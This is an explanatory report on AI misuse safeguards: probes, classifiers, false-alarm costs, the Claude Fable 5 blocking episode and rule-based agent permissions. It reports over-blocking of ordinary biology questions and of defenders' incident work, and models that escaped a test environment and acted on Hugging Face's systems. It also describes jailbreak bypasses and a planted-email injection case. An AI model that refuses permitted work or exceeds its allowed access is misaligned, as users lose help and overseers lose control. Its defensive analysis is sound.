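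A probe trained to predict the label at every token works poorly because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Training then pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so it can score the shared opening as harmless. They also average the raw scores, the totals before $\sigma$, over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word cannot get an answer flagged. Each change improved the probe, and using both improved it most.

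In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final raw score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, presumably because the probe uses the guarded model's activations while the classifier processes the text independently.

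Google uses probes in Gemini too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes for detecting cyberattacks and found that existing designs failed when inputs changed from short to long. New designs solved this, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. As at Anthropic, pairing a probe with a full language model gave the best results for the money.

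### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar human tests on four systems, including their own rebuild of the 2025 design. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets acceptable answers to more than five of eight target questions. As before, an acceptable answer scores at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing for safeguards, 2025 design = 100 | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Share of real traffic refused |
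|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, no single attack got acceptable answers to all eight questions, which is the basis for the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak. One attack got through on six or seven. It seems to qualify as universal under the definition the researchers give elsewhere in the paper, which requires an attack to work on only a majority of the target questions. The result also covers only the people in that test. Nobody in the bounty programme broke the plain two-stage system on all eight questions either, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot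 of effort.

One vulnerability is also too few for a precise comparison. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four, so finding one suggests an improvement but doesn't establish its size. The plain two-stage system's rate would have produced about two, so the test is almost no evidence that the probe improved on that system. The stronger case for the probe is that it kept protection roughly the same or better with an eighth of the computation.

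The 40-fold reduction in computing reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic says that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Both rates are below one query in a thousand, which is a minor inconvenience for most users, but chemists and biologists are refused more often because the refusals concentrate in their subjects.

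### General models against specialised guards

Outsiders cannot run Anthropic's classifiers on their own systems, so a company that wants to protect an assistant usually buys or downloads a ready-made guard, or uses a general language model as one. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared these options in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. To test the general models, the researchers asked them whether each prompt was harmful.

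All six general models in the main comparison beat all five specialised guards on the benchmark's overall score. GPT-4 scored highest and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best specialised system, NVIDIA's NeMo, wrongly flagged 18.9%, and was itself an elaborate prompt for the older GPT-3.5. Some guards detected the style of familiar jailbreaks but not harmful content. One of them, LLM Guard, missed every plainly worded harmful question in nine of the 11 categories. The paper's title refers to a well-known argument in AI that general methods backed by more computing eventually beat specialised ones.

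*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, complicates this. It tested 33 systems, with most of the specialised ones run only on the task each was mainly built for. On plainly harmful prompts, Alibaba's small Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms. It matched the best general models and was several times faster. General models still did better on jailbreaks, largely because the specialised detectors reacted to odd wording even when the request was harmless. Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks of any guard but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught nearly as many jailbreaks (90.5%) and flagged 16% of the harmless prompts.

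Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because the researchers asked them to look for harm and an injected instruction can be harmless. The original lesson was too broad, but it still holds for disguised requests, which matter most when the attacker is trying to get past the guard.

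The 2025 study also found that models often answer questions they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had classified as harmful in a separate query, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Asking the same model separately whether a prompt is harmful can therefore catch misuse that the model fails to refuse.

Anthropic has put this into practice with a method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful, in what way, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a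 false-positive rate of 1%. Since misuse is rare, a 1% rate can still mean that most of the flagged conversations are harmless. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss. The check runs too late to stop the response it assesses, but since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

### Data of an unfamiliar kind

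Classifiers often score above 99% in published tests, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows one reason to distrust such figures. Fomin, who works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. Researchers usually train a classifier on part of each dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained a linear probe on the others and tested it on the one left out.

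The AUC, the standard score here, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and by 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. The loss was very uneven, so a buyer can't predict from the headline figure how well a probe will do in a particular case. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset of hijacked tool use, but a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

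A likely explanation is that the probe partly learns to recognise the datasets. Eleven of them contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that reveals a prompt's source also reveals its label. A second classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Removing the most obvious source-revealing features also hardly changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop.

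Waibl and colleagues found a related problem when a small Mistral model scored suspiciously well on test prompts that another Mistral model had written. Its detection rate fell from 97% to 94% after the researchers had the prompts reworded. Constitutional Classifiers also learn from synthetic text, so Anthropic's tests with human attackers and real traffic are more informative than any score on held-out synthetic examples. Fomin's test only measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar data, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier can do more damage.

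### Judging what an agent does

Most of these classifiers judge text by its content. That works for weapons because a detailed recipe is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. An agent's actions are harder to judge because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before it. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases a whole disk. A content classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard judges the text around the command, but the important fact is that nobody can undo it. *AgentTrust* therefore proposes a separate check on actions. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the injections in AgentDojo, the test environment for hijacking, at about the same false-alarm rate.

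In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) separate harmful content from what they call unsafe tool use. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The supplier and amount are correct, and no message in the record looks harmful, but the user never authorised a payment.

To test the two separately, they built matched pairs of agent records. For unsafe tool use, both records in a pair had the same messages and the same final action, and differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. Three open guard models did no better than chance at picking out the unsafe record. On pairs that differed in harmful content, they were right more than 70% of the time. Yet a simple probe of the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, so the models contained the relevant information but didn't use it in their verdicts.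 The tool-use pairs cover a narrow kind of error, in which the tool's description lacks some information, so they don't show that a probe would notice the unauthorised payment.

Jiao and Anderson then trained a linear probe on complete agent records from six benchmarks. It scored 80.7 on a 100-point measure that counts safe and unsafe records equally, against 62.3 for the best existing guard. When they tested the probe on each benchmark after training it on the other five, as Fomin did, it scored 62.6 and the guard 61.1. More elaborate versions of the probe reached 65.7. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from training on records similar to the test records, and a company whose agent uses unusual tools should expect scores closer to the lower figures.

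Longer records make misuse harder to detect, because the step that matters may be a single line among pages of search results. The trouble Kramár and colleagues had with long inputs could arise here too. A classifier that reads only the latest step avoids this problem but can't see the user's request, which it needs to recognize that a payment exceeds what the user asked for. The classifier also needs to know which tools exist and what they do. Fomin notes that Llama Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 accept only text and have no place for tool descriptions.

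Tool output is also hard to classify because much of it consists of normal instructions, such as a manual or an email asking for a signed form. The source of an instruction therefore matters as much as its wording. *StepGuard* (2026) takes this into account by treating an agent's step as unsafe if it follows injected instructions, relies on untrusted information, goes beyond what the user authorised or advances a harmful plan. Using a sensitive tool does not by itself make a step unsafe.

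When an agent probes a server for security holes, a classifier can't check who owns the server any more than the main model can, and the commands can be identical whether the work is routine or criminal.

### Two attacks, two kinds of evidence

In case A, where a supplier's email tells the office assistant to send out the customer list, a classifier can look for the planted instructions or for the actions that follow. A classifier that checks the email has to tell an attack apart from ordinary business requests. When Fomin left a collection of real office emails from the energy company Enron out of the training data, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. In the same study, a general model given one particular prompt caught 93% of planted instructions but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. PIGuard's much better figures come from collections of prompts, and Waibl and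 colleagues did not test agents.

The actions are clearer evidence, because the user's request didn't call for opening the customer database or writing to a stranger. But a classifier still has to compare the actions with the request reliably, and the guards in Jiao and Anderson's test mostly failed to do so.

Case B, the fraudster who asks for deceptive emails, looks more like ordinary content moderation. Blunt requests are easy to catch, and GPT-4 flagged 96.7% of the openly worded fraud questions in the first BELLS study. A careful fraudster would ask for a polite notice that a supplier's bank details have changed. Such a notice could be the start of a theft, but it is routine when the supplier sends it. An exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the email, helps only if the fraudster has revealed the plan somewhere in the conversation.

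An office defending itself in case A also has fewer options than the model's provider. A probe needs the main model's activations, so an office that rents its model over the internet can't add one to that model. It can put a text classifier in front of the tools, or run a small open model alongside and probe the small model's activations.

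## What do false alarms cost, and what did the Claude Fable releases show?

If misuse is rare, a classifier that is rarely wrong can still raise mostly false alarms. Security engineers ran into this problem decades ago in intrusion detection, the automated search of computer records for signs of a break-in. In 2026 it became a commercial and political problem for Anthropic, which released its most capable public model with very broad classifiers and then spent five months narrowing them.

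### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on the share of all sessions that are misuse, $m$ (the base rate), the share of misuse that the classifier catches, $d$, and the false-positive rate, $f$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{m\,d}{m\,d+(1-m)\,f}.$$

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, and 100 of them are misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless sessions, which is about the rate at which the version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that uses the least compute refused real traffic. The classifier raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so under 2% of the alarms are real. Catching every case of misuse would add only five true alarms, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double the share of alarms that are real.

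Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins. If the detector catches 70% of the records that reveal a break-in and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if it catches every record of a break-in. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop taking such alarms seriously. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a warning device by the time half its alarms are false.

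The usual remedy is a second check on whatever the first one flags, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. If the second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false alarms remain, so the share that are real rises to about 64%, but five more real cases are missed. This assumes that the two stages err independently. If both react to the same vocabulary, such as any mention of a virus, the second stage might keep 20% of the false alarms instead, and only 8% of the remaining alarms would be real.

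How much a low share of true alarms matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to read every flagged session, 5,000 false alarms waste a lot of work. If the system blocks flagged sessions automatically, with 5,000 false alarms for 95 true ones, blocking is worthwhile only if the average case of misuse does more than about 53 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a session. Help with a biological weapon is easily that harmful, but a deceptive email may not be. The provider can also reduce the harm from each false alarm, for example by sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

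### A launch with a wide safety margin

Anthropic took that approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. A less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyberdefenders. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities on a large scale to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. To release the model quickly, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, and it admitted that this would reroute harmless ones.

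The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the example of 10 million sessions, a rate of 5% would mean 500,000 interventions for at most 100 cases of misuse, or at most one case per 5,000 interventions. No review team could read that many sessions, so the classifiers had to act without human review. Many of these interventions were correct by Anthropic's standards, because it meant to block dual-use research no matter who asked for it. But a student or vaccine researcher still lost access to the better model.

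Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why some of the false alarms were deliberate. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of probably harmless ones that Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that shifts a request slightly past the boundary therefore usually unlocks only something in the margin, so the attacker gains little. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

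Before release, outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

### The bypass and the export controls

Someone got past Fable's restrictions on cyberattacks within days, according to Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Researchers at Amazon also reported that they could prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable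 way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether the technique had exposed anything that less capable models couldn't do. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which lifted the controls on June 30. The result also counts against the original classifiers, because if a much weaker model will do the same work, blocking that work in Fable inconveniences programmers and barely slows an attacker.

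Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known method, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a variation. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

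During the suspension, thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no classifier could draw so fine a line between attack and defence, and that to stop people getting around it, Anthropic would have to either allow similar requests or take away much of Fable's ability to code. The argument has force because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws. In September Anthropic moved towards allowing such requests. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could search for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. This permitted much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get in June.

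### Who got blocked

The blocks affected an average of under 5% of sessions, but they were spread unevenly. The day after Fable's release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable answered the question normally soon afterwards.

A small outside test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 120 multiple-choice exam questions through Anthropic's coding tool. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

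| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that the classifier blocks school biology more often than virology, but enough to show that it wasn't separating coursework from dangerous research. The cyber classifier may have reacted mainly to code and commands, whereas exam questions test concepts, so the absence of blocks in computer security doesn't show that it was precise.

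Professional testers had similar trouble, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Fable handed Opus about 8% of the tasks in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked ones and 56% when each block counted as a failure. The fallback therefore solved much of the problem for people who only needed a good answer, but it didn't help anyone measure what Fable itself could do.

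A block can disrupt more work in an agent than in a chat. Developers using Fable through Anthropic's API got a refusal by default and had to turn on the fallback themselves. In the exam test, blocks in the coding tool also appeared as errors, which could stop a larger job that depended on the answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported complaints from users whose sessions had stopped partway through a task.

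The safeguards also reduced customers' privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, so that it could study attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests under this requirement.

### Defenders who could not get help

The most serious known case of over-blocking came in July, during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent had taken thousands of actions on the company's systems over several days, and the security team wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct them from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from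 an attacker and blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Since Opus refused too, sending it Fable's blocked requests would not have solved the problem. The published accounts don't make clear whether the refusals came from the models' training or from separate classifiers, though the effect on the defenders was the same.

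Before Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, it pointed out that no usage policy bound the attacker, while safeguards were blocking its own investigators. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, that had escaped a closed test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. The case shows that a false alarm can do a lot of harm at the wrong moment, though it isn't an example of a criminal exploiting weak safeguards while strong ones hindered the victim. A simple count of blocked requests would give this false alarm the same weight as one triggered by a student's question about giraffes.

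Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model before an attack happens, and to pick one they can run themselves. Running it themselves would also keep stolen passwords and attack data inside the company.

Anthropic's remedy is to vet people in advance through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users models with looser safeguards. Vetting lowers $m$ in the base-rate formula for the approved group, so an alarm about one of its members is even less likely to be real and the provider can block less. But a company that applies for access after a break-in has begun may get it too late.

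### How the blocks fell

In August Anthropic began to undo the broad biology restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, got comments on the changes from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. After that, most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork got through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research.

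Two more rounds of loosening followed. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the last, which came with Fable 5.2 in November.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | New biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September | Fable 5.1 may search for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards |
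| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks: 60% fewer for cyber, 40% fewer for biology | Fable 5.1 |

If cyber and biology made up nearly all the blocks, the November figures imply that about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 were for cybersecurity. The two cyber reductions can't reliably be multiplied to show that cyber blocks fell by 84% from the summer to November, because the September figure covers only Anthropic's coding tool and the November one comes from early testing across three products.

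The 85% figure also changed meaning. In August, it described all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products, but in the Fable 5.1 announcement it described only harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes the 60% cut in cyber blocks as a reduction in false positives, but says that part of it came from allowing vulnerability searches. Allowing requests that the old rules were meant to block is a change of policy, and the classifier may be no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

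These figures show that the June restrictions were much broader than they had to be for Anthropic to accept the risk. They don't show that protection stayed the same, because a developer can cut blocks by any amount by raising the classifier's threshold. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. It had two outside organisations test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, along with automated attacks by Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less serious jailbreaks may exist, and these tests don't measure how much real misuse the classifiers missed, which nobody can count directly.

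Better evidence would come from outsiders running the same attacks and the same harmless requests before and after each change. Anthropic's research on Constitutional Classifiers came closer by reporting attacks and refusals together. The Fable announcements mostly give just the drop in blocked requests, which users can only partly confirm from their own experience.

### Safeguards that users could not see

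One safeguard in Fable 5 gave users no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited how effective the answers were. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

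The reaction was fierce, and the next evening Anthropic backed down and said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company apologised and explained its original choice. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

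The argument for hiding safeguards is sound but limited. An attacker learns from each visible block that a particular wording failed, and after enough attempts learns roughly where the boundary lies. The developer then has to block a wide margin of requests around the harmful ones, including some from harmless users. An attacker who gets a mediocre answer because of a hidden safeguard may assume the model can't do better and give up.

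An honest researcher would make the same mistake, so a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one. A user who sees a block can rephrase the question or try another model, but one who receives quietly weakened code may spend days looking for the fault, or publish a comparison that underrates the model. Hidden errors are also hard to correct, because users don't complain about blocks they can't see. Anthropic credited customer feedback when it loosened the visible safeguards in September. If it had kept the hidden safeguard, outsiders would have struggled to check the claim of very few false positives.

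Secrecy gives less protection against a determined attacker than it first appears to, because once Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, anyone could suspect it was affecting Fable's answers and compare them with another model's.

Some of the anger was about the safeguard's purpose. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and critics thought it was using safety measures against its rivals. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from catching up with the United States in chips and the software that runs them. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. A visible notice addresses the complaint about trust, but researchers who receive one still don't get the better model.

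### The pause on new releases

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

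The pause on general release is separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline, although the article conflates the two. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the pause on general release. That pause has no fixed end date, and ending it depends on better classifiers.

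Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with far fewer blocks and described its safeguards as equally robust. The two positions are compatible because a missed attack can do more damage with a more capable model, so a miss rate that is acceptable for Fable 5.2 may be too high for its successor.

Anthropic chose to wait rather than release the new model with a very wide margin and narrow it later, as it had done in June. Amodei did not say in his statement whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or could stop them only by blocking too much harmless work. Outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, now work inside Anthropic with employee-like access to its models, which could let them measure both the missed attacks and the blocked harmless work.

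## How do hard rules detect and block misuse?

A hard rule checks an action against conditions that someone wrote in advance, so the same input always gets the same answer. A classifier instead estimates how likely the action is to be misuse. Most of the ideas behind hard rules for agents date from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers needed a way to safely run programs that nobody had fully checked.

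### Three older ideas

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson described the reference monitor, which decides whether a program may use a resource such as a file. Anderson required that every access pass through the monitor, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A language model that approves or rejects tool calls can't meet the last requirement, however accurate it is, because nobody can fully analyse its billions of parameters.

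Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The office assistant violates this principle because it can query the customer database even while summarising supplier emails.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what can go wrong when a program has more authority than the person using it. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records, although the user had no permission to change them.

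Aljumaily and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent re-creates this problem. In case A, a supplier's email contains planted instructions. The supplier can't open the customer database, but the assistant can. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. If users had needed to give the compiler a token for the output file, a user without access to the billing records couldn't have made it write to them.

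### Rules that raise an alarm

The simplest detection rule is a signature, a fixed pattern such as a command that erases a disk or an address that thieves have used before. Signatures cover only misuse that someone has already seen or imagined. A threshold can catch unfamiliar misuse if there is enough of it, but only if the threshold counts the right thing. In case A the whole customer list leaves in one email, so a limit on emails per hour would miss the theft, but a limit on records per database query would catch it.

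AgentShield plants decoy tools and credentials, but records can also be decoys. The office could add an invented customer to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that someone had taken the customer list.

Other rules look for a forbidden sequence of actions. With $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the agent's tool calls and $C$ for the company's own addresses, the office could raise an alarm at call $a_j$ if

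$$a_j=\text{send}(r,\dots),\quad r\notin C,\quad\text{and}\quad a_i=\text{query}(\text{customers})\ \text{ for some } i<j.$$

This catches the theft in case A, where neither call would be suspicious alone. It also goes off whenever an employee asks the assistant to look up an order and email the customer about it, so someone would have to review many false alarms.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have a language model reconsider the step, although that last response again relies on a model's judgement. On a benchmark of risky code, AgentSpec's rules intercepted more than 90% of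 unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. The benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would stop attackers who know them.

### Boundaries for the office assistant

In case A, a boundary should block the two harmful calls (the query to the customer database and the email to a stranger) but allow the summary for a colleague. Boundaries vary in how precisely they separate the harmful calls from the summary.

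An allow-list of tools is the crudest hard rule. The assistant needs the inbox, the database and the email tool for its various jobs, so a single list covering every job has to include all three tools and would allow both harmful calls. The list would still stop the assistant from running commands on a server, which none of its jobs requires.

Checks on arguments, such as the rule that email may go only to company addresses, limit what the agent may pass to a tool. That rule stops the theft only after the assistant has read the customer list, and it also blocks every email to a customer.

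Permissions based on the user's task avoid that problem by changing with each request. For the summary, the assistant is allowed to read this week's supplier emails and write to one colleague. Both harmful calls fail because the task requires neither the database nor the stranger's address. For another task, the same assistant could be allowed to write to a customer.

Writing such permissions by hand for every request would be impractical. In Progent, a system from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. The permissions are rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows.

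Some tasks reveal what they need only along the way. An agent that has to work through a to-do list in an email can't know which tools it will need until it reads the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose changes as the agent works. With $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that the current rules $P$ allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules $P'$ only if

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, and the operator can let either a person or a fixed setting decide. Planted text may cause the model to draft bad rules, but those rules can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

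### Marking untrusted data

Taint tracking depends on where data came from instead of which task the agent is doing. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each value. The integrity label $I$ is trusted or untrusted, and the label $R$ is the set of people who may read the value. If the agent computes a value $y$ from $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then

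$$I(y)=\text{trusted only if every } I(x_k)=\text{trusted},\qquad R(y)=R(x_1)\cap\dots\cap R(x_n).$$

One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. The basic flow rule allows an action with consequences only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. A second rule allows the agent to send content $y$ to a set of recipients $S$ only if

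$$S\subseteq R(y).$$

In case A, either rule blocks the email that would send the list to the stranger. The first applies because the model that proposed sending it had read untrusted emails, and the second because the stranger isn't permitted to read the customer database. The second rule would block the email even if the user had mistakenly asked to send it.

Unfortunately, the basic rule also blocks the summary. Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt shaped a model's output, so the cautious choice is to give the output every label in the prompt, including those on the supplier emails.

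The second rule also causes trouble if the office labels email in one natural way, with the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. If two emails come from different suppliers, the user is the only permitted reader of both, so the colleague may not read a summary of them. To allow this, the office would have to label its incoming mail as readable by all staff.

To send the summary safely, the office has to keep the emails away from the model that chooses the actions. The table shows what each boundary would do in case A, assuming reading the database doesn't count as an action with consequences under the flow rule.

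| Boundary | Query to customer database | List emailed to stranger | Summary emailed to colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool allow-list for all jobs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Company addresses only | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
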